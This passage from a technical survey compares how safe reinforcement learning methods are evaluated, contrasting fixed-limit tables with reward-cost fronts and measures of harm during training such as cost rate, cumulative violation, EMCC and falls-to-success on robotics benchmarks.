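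Sweeping λ still has a limitation, because no fixed λ singles out the right mixture of A and C. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem in which no weighted sum of rewards can induce the optimal policy. This is consistent with the result of Qiu and colleagues, because a policy can maximise a weighted sum without being the only policy that does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make λ part of what the agent observes and keep updating it after training. The agent then keeps switching between behaviours, and over time its actions follow the optimal policy.

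Qiu and colleagues favor another score, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which is the larger of a policy's weighted shortfalls from the best reward and the best cost. B's reward is 16 below that of C, which has the best reward, and its cost is 20 above that of A, which has the lowest cost. With a weight of 0.6 on reward and 0.4 on cost, B scores 9.6, A scores 12 and C scores 16. Lower is better, so B ranks first. Their training algorithms for this score cover only random policies, and they leave deterministic policies as an open question.

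It is unclear how much this matters for deep networks. PPO trains stochastic policies, so in principle a policy can mix two routes, but randomness in the motor commands at each step may not produce a random choice between them.

### Noise, smoothing and computing time

Every point on a measured front is uncertain in both reward and cost. On Hopper at a cost limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's results had a standard deviation of 623 in reward, about a third of the average, and 199 in cost, just under half of the average. Spoor and colleagues draw confidence bands for both measures, but a list of undominated methods doesn't show this uncertainty.

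Chance alone can produce something that looks like a front. Suppose 25 policies are equally good and differ only through independent errors in measured reward and cost. In order of increasing cost, the tenth policy is undominated only if its reward is higher than those of the nine before it, which has a probability of 1/10. In general, the kth policy has a probability of 1/k, and these probabilities sum to 3.8, so on average about four of the 25 policies appear undominated. Among the undominated policies, reward rises with cost, as it would in a real trade-off. With eight equally good methods, the expected number is 2.7.

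Averaging over seeds can also produce a point that no run reached. If half the runs at λ = 0.5 end on A and half on C, the plotted average dominates B, although none of the runs does.

Smoothing removes some noise but can shift the curve, and Spoor and colleagues attribute the fixed multipliers' missed targets to this shift. On Push and Hopper, reward even falls slightly over short stretches as cost rises. They suspect that smoothing across seeds with very different results also caused these drops.

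More runs would help, but at the Leiden study's 23 core-hours per run, curves for eight methods on its eight tasks would take about 370,000 core-hours, with 250 runs per method and task. A smaller design with five limits and five seeds needs only 25 runs per method and task, though it would miss narrow bends in the curve.

### Should cost below the limit earn credit?

Ray and colleagues argue that safety saturates, and this is also an objection to fronts. If a cost of 25 is safe enough, reducing it to 5 has no further benefit, yet a method that does so can stay on the front with very little reward. Hypervolume is worse in this respect because it adds area for the reduction.

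You can account for saturation by treating every cost below the limit as equal to the limit. With a limit of 25, Cautious's best result becomes a reward of 14 at a cost of 25, and Bold's reward of 24 at the same cost dominates it. With a limit of 20, Bold's better result violates the limit and Cautious wins. This comparison therefore gives a clear answer only if you know the limit.

In benchmarks, the acceptable amount of harm is often unknown. Spoor and colleagues observe that people often set the limit arbitrarily. Even the task-specific limits that Li and colleagues defend reflect how hard a task is, not how much harm is acceptable. The argument from Ray and colleagues is strongest when whoever sets the limit has an engineering reason for the number.

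The objection applies to how people score a front more than to the front itself. A complete front contains a best policy for any cost limit, along with many policies that nobody with that limit would want. A user who learns the limit later can still find the best policy on the front, but a table of results for a limit of 25 doesn't show which policy is best if the limit turns out to be 10.

### One policy for many limits

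Producing a curve requires much less training for the few methods whose policies take the limit as an input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains such a policy, which can adapt to limits not used in training. The method's updates take more computation than those of Lagrangian methods.

Most of the methods in the later examples learn from recorded data. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) give the agent a cost budget that changes as it acts. Their method, BCRL, first learns the lowest future cost that can follow each action, regardless of reward. It then learns to maximise reward using only actions whose lowest future cost is within the current budget. With a budget of 5, for example, the agent could take a detour whose lowest future cost is 3 but not a shortcut whose lowest future cost is 7 (ignoring discounting).

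Subtracting costs from the budget works if nothing is random. Suppose instead that the detour costs nothing but leads to a bad spot with a minimum future cost of 6 in 40% of cases, and to a good spot with a minimum of 1 in the rest. The average minimum is still 3, which leaves 2 of the budget of 5 to spare. In the bad spot, however, every action would exceed that budget. BCRL therefore sets the new budget to the new minimum plus the spare amount, which gives 8 in the bad spot and 3 in the good one. These average to 5, so the expected cost stays within the limit, although a single episode can exceed it. The guarantee assumes that the minimum costs are exact, but in practice the agent estimates them from data.

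Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with four other methods that can serve several limits, on 38 tasks. The results are averages over three seeds at each of three limits, with cost again divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is unsafe. Each cell gives reward, then cost:

| Method | 21 robot tasks (SafetyGym) | 8 robot tasks (BulletGym) | 9 driving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
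| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

In each group of tasks, BCRL has the highest reward among the methods that meet the cost limit. On the 21 robot tasks, a front would keep both BCRL and CDT, which earned about 40% more reward but exceeded the limit by 6%. However, small differences in cost can also decide which methods stay on a front. On the driving tasks, CDT would stay on it only because its cost is 0.80 and BCRL's is 0.81, although BCRL earned far more reward.

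Each of these methods could be plotted as a whole curve of reward against cost, but averaging over the cost limits reduces the curve to a point. Averaging can also hide a failure at the strictest limit. For example, costs of 15, 14 and 20 under limits of 10, 20 and 40 become 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5 when each is divided by its limit. Their average is 0.9, which passes because it is below 1.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced CAPS, reports results separately for two sets of cost limits. One version of CAPS was safe on 28 of 38 tasks when the limit was 10 or 20, depending on the task, but on only 18 when those limits were halved. It did better than CDT in both cases. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports results separately for two limits, 20 and 40. Its method trains a single policy,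 then adjusts the policy's target reward until the cost is within the limit. At a limit of 20, it was the only method safe on every task.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* lets the user specify both a target reward and a cost budget, even for a task the agent hasn't seen. The agent then adapts using its growing history, without changing its weights. Any of these methods would let researchers measure 25 points on a curve with little computation beyond the test episodes. But all 25 would come from one training run, so an unlucky seed could shift the whole curve. A fair comparison would still need several training runs of each method.

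## Does a table or a front show which methods explore safely?

Fixed-limit tables and fronts usually take their costs from the end of training, so neither includes the harm an agent did while it was learning. The final cost can be a poor guide to that harm. These are the results for four methods on CRAX's Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, with a limit of 25:

| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Cost during training |
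|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | Exceeded the limit |
| PID Lagrangian | 2,416 | 14.3 | Exceeded the limit, but less than PPO-Lagrangian |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Exceeded the limit most, by over 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | Stayed within the limit |

In a fixed-limit table, all four methods count as safe and PPO-Lagrangian ranks first. On a front, PPO-Lagrangian dominates PID Lagrangian, with slightly more reward at slightly less cost. But Tomilin and colleagues found that PID Lagrangian violated the limit less during training and earned more reward over the whole run. The gaps in the final results are small enough to be due to chance, so the two methods probably perform about equally by the end and differ mainly in their behavior during training.

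A final score can even make unsafe training look good. On CRAX's hardest level, Tomilin and colleagues trained first with plain PPO, which has no constraint, and then with a safe method that started from PPO's network. On Walker Pathway, this gave better final results than using the safe method throughout. A table of final results would show this as an improvement, although the first half of training had no safety constraint.

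### Adding up the harm

Ray and colleagues recommend judging exploration by everything the agent does in training, as opposed to separate test episodes. Their measure is the cost rate:

ρ = (total cost in training) / (total steps in training)

Multiplying ρ by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode over all of training, which you can compare with the limit d.

Stooke and colleagues count only the cost above the limit. If π_k is the policy at update k, their total violation is

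V = Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

Tomilin and colleagues average the same excess over training and divide it by the limit. If C(t) is the episode cost after t steps and training runs from T₀ to T₁, the cumulative violation is

CumViol = [1 / (d(T₁ − T₀))] ∫ max(0, C(t) − d) dt

A value of 0 means cost never exceeded the limit, and a value of 1 means the average excess equaled the limit.

Here are four invented runs of ten updates each, with 1,000-step episodes:

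| Run | Cost at each update | Cost rate | V at d = 25 | CumViol at d = 25 | V at d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 every time | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swinging | 45 and 5 in turn | 0.025 | 100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Bad start | 115 once, then 15 | 0.025 | 90 | 0.36 | 65 |
| Parked | 0 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four runs end within a cost limit of 25. The first three have the same cost rate because their total cost is the same. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that equal total costs typically mean equal risk, so a measure should also include cost below the limit. They concede that a run with large swings is clearly less desirable than a steady one with the same cost rate.

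If the cost represents wear on a joint, the three runs did equal damage. But if something breaks at the limit, the lower-cost episodes in Swinging and Bad start did not repair what broke in the higher-cost ones.

V and CumViol separate these runs, but the order depends on the limit d. Swinging is the worst run at a limit of 25, while at 50 only Bad start ever exceeds the limit. Reporting these measures at a single limit therefore hides how the order changes, as it does in a table of final results.

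Longer training can also reduce the effect of a bad beginning on the cost rate and CumViol. If Bad start continued for another 90 updates at a cost of 15, its cost rate would fall from 0.025 to 0.016 and its CumViol from 0.36 to 0.036, while V would stay at 90. Ray and colleagues chose a rate over a total so that they could compare runs of different lengths, but they warn about this effect when the lengths are very unequal.

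Even V and CumViol use average costs, as the usual test of a final policy does, so safe episodes can offset harmful ones within a batch. Noise, by contrast, inflates V, because measurements above the limit add to it but those below don't reduce it. If each of Stooke and colleagues' cost measurements has a standard error of about 8, as estimated earlier, a policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit adds an average of about 3 to V at every update. Over the roughly 3,000 updates of a 40-million-step run, that adds about 10,000.

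Including the cost rate changes one of the Safety Gym comparisons. TRPO-Lagrangian beat PPO-Lagrangian on final reward and final violation but had a slightly higher cost rate, so neither method is better on all three measures. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate may be lower partly because its agent did less, since it also earned less reward.

### Learning speed and violation in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues pair cumulative violation with a measure of how early the reward arrives. Reward efficiency is

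RewEff = [1 / (R*(T₁ − T₀))] ∫ R(t) dt

where R(t) is the episode reward after t steps and R* is the best final reward among the safe methods compared on that task. Suppose two methods both finish at R*. If one climbs steadily to R* over the first fifth of training and stays there, its efficiency is 0.9. If the other climbs steadily for the whole run, its efficiency is 0.5.

They calculated both measures for PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on the eight Level 1 tasks, using ten seeds. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, followed by PPO-Lagrangian at 0.51 and PID Lagrangian at 0.48. P3O also had the highest violation on every task where any method broke the limit, except Point Circle.

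These two results may have the same cause. Reward efficiency includes reward the agent earns while it is over the limit, and risky behaviour often earns high reward. P3O raises its small initial penalty by only 10% at a time, which may give the agent time to collect reward from unsafe behaviour. Counting only the reward earned within the limit would help separate fast learning from risk-taking.

On every task where either method violated the limit, PID violated it less than PPO-Lagrangian, as its damping terms are meant to ensure. The two methods had similar reward efficiency on average, but PPO-Lagrangian did better on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, while PID did better on Point Circle and Humanoid Velocity. This is the best evidence for PID in CRAX, but the main results table doesn't include it.

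Ranking methods by their violations is easier than judging whether a violation is large. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's average excess per episode was more than the limit of 25. Episodes last at most 2,000 steps, so over 500 million steps P3O accumulated more than 6 million units of cost above the limit. But an excess of 25 is about 2% of plain PPO's final excess on this task. P3O therefore looks unsafe when its excess is divided by the limit, but fairly safe when it is divided by PPO's excess, as Safety Gym does for final costs.

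Some tasks can't show which methods explore safely. On Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, where the limit doesn't bind, none of the four methods exceeded it at any point. On Point Push and Point Circle, all four exceeded it noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them, so a method that starts with no knowledge of the task may be unable to avoid violations entirely.

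### One long violation or several short ones

A robot that spends eight steps in a row inside a hazard has the same cost as one that clips its edge eight times. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that the long stay is usually more dangerous. They add that brief contact with the edge teaches the agent more about where the hazard begins, though they don't test this separately. Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

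1. For each episode, divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Average the results over batches.

In symbols, EMCC = E[max_τ (m_τ / l_τ)], where m_τ is the longest unsafe run in episode τ and l_τ is the episode's length. Suppose a batch has three 50-step episodes whose longest unsafe runs are 2, 8 and 3 steps. The ratios are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.06, so the batch scores 0.16. If the next batch scores 0.06, the average over the two batches is 0.11. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches.

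They tested five methods with three seeds each, partly on a small task of their own called Circle2D. The agent earns more the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle, and the best safe route goes around to a corridor on the far side. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. These are three of the results on the hardest version (WCSAC is a method that constrains the average cost of the worst half of outcomes):

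| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −19.2 | 8.3 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| WCSAC | −15.4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −4.4 | 9.0 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the final results, WCSAC dominates CPO and is the only one of the three methods within the limit. The two have the same cost rate, but in the last third of training, WCSAC's worst batches still included unsafe runs of about 25 steps (half an episode), compared with about 10 for CPO. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, although its final policy is less safe than WCSAC's.

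The TRPO-Lagrangian row shows a weakness of EMCC. The method has the lowest score, but its agent had learned to walk straight through the forbidden circle. An EMCC of 0.19 corresponds to between nine and ten steps in a row, and the final policy's cost is 9, so nearly all of its unsafe steps come in one unbroken stretch. EMCC measures how long the worst stretches are, not how often they happen. An agent that crosses the circle in every episode can therefore score better than one that occasionally stays inside a little longer. The problem is visible in the cost rate, which is almost twice CPO's. Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. If both are flat and cost is above the limit, the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

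EMCC also depends on batch size. On Circle2D, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch, while WCSAC and the other SAC-based methods collected one. Suppose 1% of episodes score 0.4 and the rest score zero. The worst tenth of batches then averages 0.04 with one episode per batch and 0.38 with ten, even though the agent behaves the same way.

CPO's advantage over WCSAC is therefore more convincing than it looks, because CPO had the larger batches. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the last third of training (0.21 against 0.58). This reversal is less convincing because TRPO-Lagrangian's batches held 20 episodes, which could account for part of the EMCC gap.

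Whether long violations should count for more depends on the hazard. A vase breaks on the first touch, but a motor may withstand ten short periods of overheating and fail after one long one.

### A front with training harm on one axis

Stooke and colleagues combined a fixed limit with a front. For their DoggoGoal2 experiment, they set the limit at 50 and plotted final reward against V, with one point for each value of the integral gain K_I. As in a table, the limit defines what counts as harm, but readers can decide how much harm during training they would accept for a better final policy.

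Adding a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 moved the whole front toward higher reward and less violation. With this gain, the method reached combinations of high reward and fairly low violation that the ordinary update didn't reach at any tested K_I. This is stronger evidence for the proportional term than a comparison at one setting, where the ordinary method might have had a bad K_I.

The front leaves out violations that occur during tuning. Finding the best K_I on a physical robot would require trying several values, and the violations from the discarded runs would count too. A method that does well across a wide range of gains is therefore more useful on a real machine than one that excels at a single setting. This also favors the proportional term, which helped across a wide range of K_I.

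The front also applies to only one limit. A limit of 25 or 100 would change V and could change the shape of the front.

### Methods that are safe because they do nothing

The Parked run gets a perfect score on every measure of harm, and FOCOPS comes close to this on Humanoid Velocity. FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods with no violations during training, but its reward was 228, about 4% of plain PPO's. The robot stayed under the speed limit because it barely learned to move.

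*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, July 2026) pairs PPO with a separate recovery controller that takes over when a robot leaves a designated safe region. The paper measures safe exploration by how many times the robot falls before it can do its task. This metric, falls-to-success, counts the falls before the average recent reward reaches a threshold and stays there for about 5% of the run.

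Some seeds never reach the success threshold, and it isn't obvious how to count them. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the falls of an unsuccessful seed as a lower bound on its falls-to-success, because nobody knows how many more it would have had before succeeding. Treating those falls as the full total would rank a robot that never moves and never falls as the safest. The paper averages falls-to-success over the successful seeds and always reports how many seeds succeeded. You have to read the two numbers together, because an unreliable method can look good on the average alone if its few successful seeds had few falls.

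These are their results on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with a bar of 2,250 and ten seeds:

| Method | Final reward | Falls in the whole run | Seeds that reached the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 259 | 37,600 | 0 |
| CPO | 1,153 | 838 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,530 | 3,586 | 0 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 | 10 |

CPO and SafeExplorer had about the same number of falls, but CPO never learned the task to the required standard, while SafeExplorer did so on every seed, typically after about 24 falls. SafeExplorer fell 866 times per run on average, so most falls in a typical run probably came after it had met that standard, and falls-to-success does not count them.

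The choice of reward bar matters in the same way as the cost limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 2,400 on all ten seeds after about one fall, while SafeExplorer reached it on nine seeds after about eight falls. At bars of 2,850 and above, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore plot the results at seven bars per robot, which gives a kind of front of falls against ability.

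The comparison also depends on whether falls are counted while SafeExplorer's recovery controller is being trained. On Ant, the controller fell 17,723 times during that training. PPO fell 43 times as often as SafeExplorer if those falls are left out, but only 2.0 times as often if they are included. Including them lowers the ratio from 255 to 21 on HalfCheetah, and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot.

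Daneshmand and colleagues report both sets of figures. They argue that the controller can learn in simulation or a protective rig, and that many training runs can share the same controller. That is reasonable if such a rig exists. But CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no recovery controller, so the comparison tests the value of having one as well as the quality of the learning method. If we count every fall, CPO did far less damage on Ant than SafeExplorer, though it also learned much less.

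### Which format suits which reader

The choice of measure has to come before the choice between a table and a front. Each measure has a different gap:

| Measure | Does it change with d? | Can a method that never learns score well? | Can safe periods offset harmful ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total or cumulative violation | Yes | Yes | Only within a batch |
| EMCC | No | Yes | Hardly, but frequency doesn't count |
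| Reward efficiency | No | No | It ignores harm |
| Falls-to-success | No, but it changes with the bar | No | No, but counting stops at the bar |

If you train in a simulator and deploy only the final policy, violations during training hurt nobody, so the final policy's cost is the right measure. A fixed-limit table is enough if it uses your limit, and a front is better if you don't know your limit yet. Training curves still help you check that the final policy doesn't just look good because training stopped at a lucky point.

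If you train on a physical machine, neither a table nor a front helps if its costs come from the end of training. A table is useful if it lists total violation at your limit next to the final reward, or the number of falls if falls are what break the machine. It should also count any harm from pretraining and tuning that will happen on the machine itself. If every unsafe step does about the same damage, the cost rate is a better column than total violation.

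**If you are comparing algorithms for safe exploration in general**, the front that Stooke and colleagues drew is the better format, ideally repeated at several limits, because no one amount of training harm is right for every user. A method that never learns can still be on such a front. FOCOPS would be on it for Humanoid Velocity, with zero violation and a reward of 228, but readers would see its low reward, which they would not in a table that gives only violations and ranks it first.

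If a single accident is unacceptable, averages are unsuitable, whether they appear in a table or on a front. You would need the highest cost of any single episode in any training run, which none of these measures provides.
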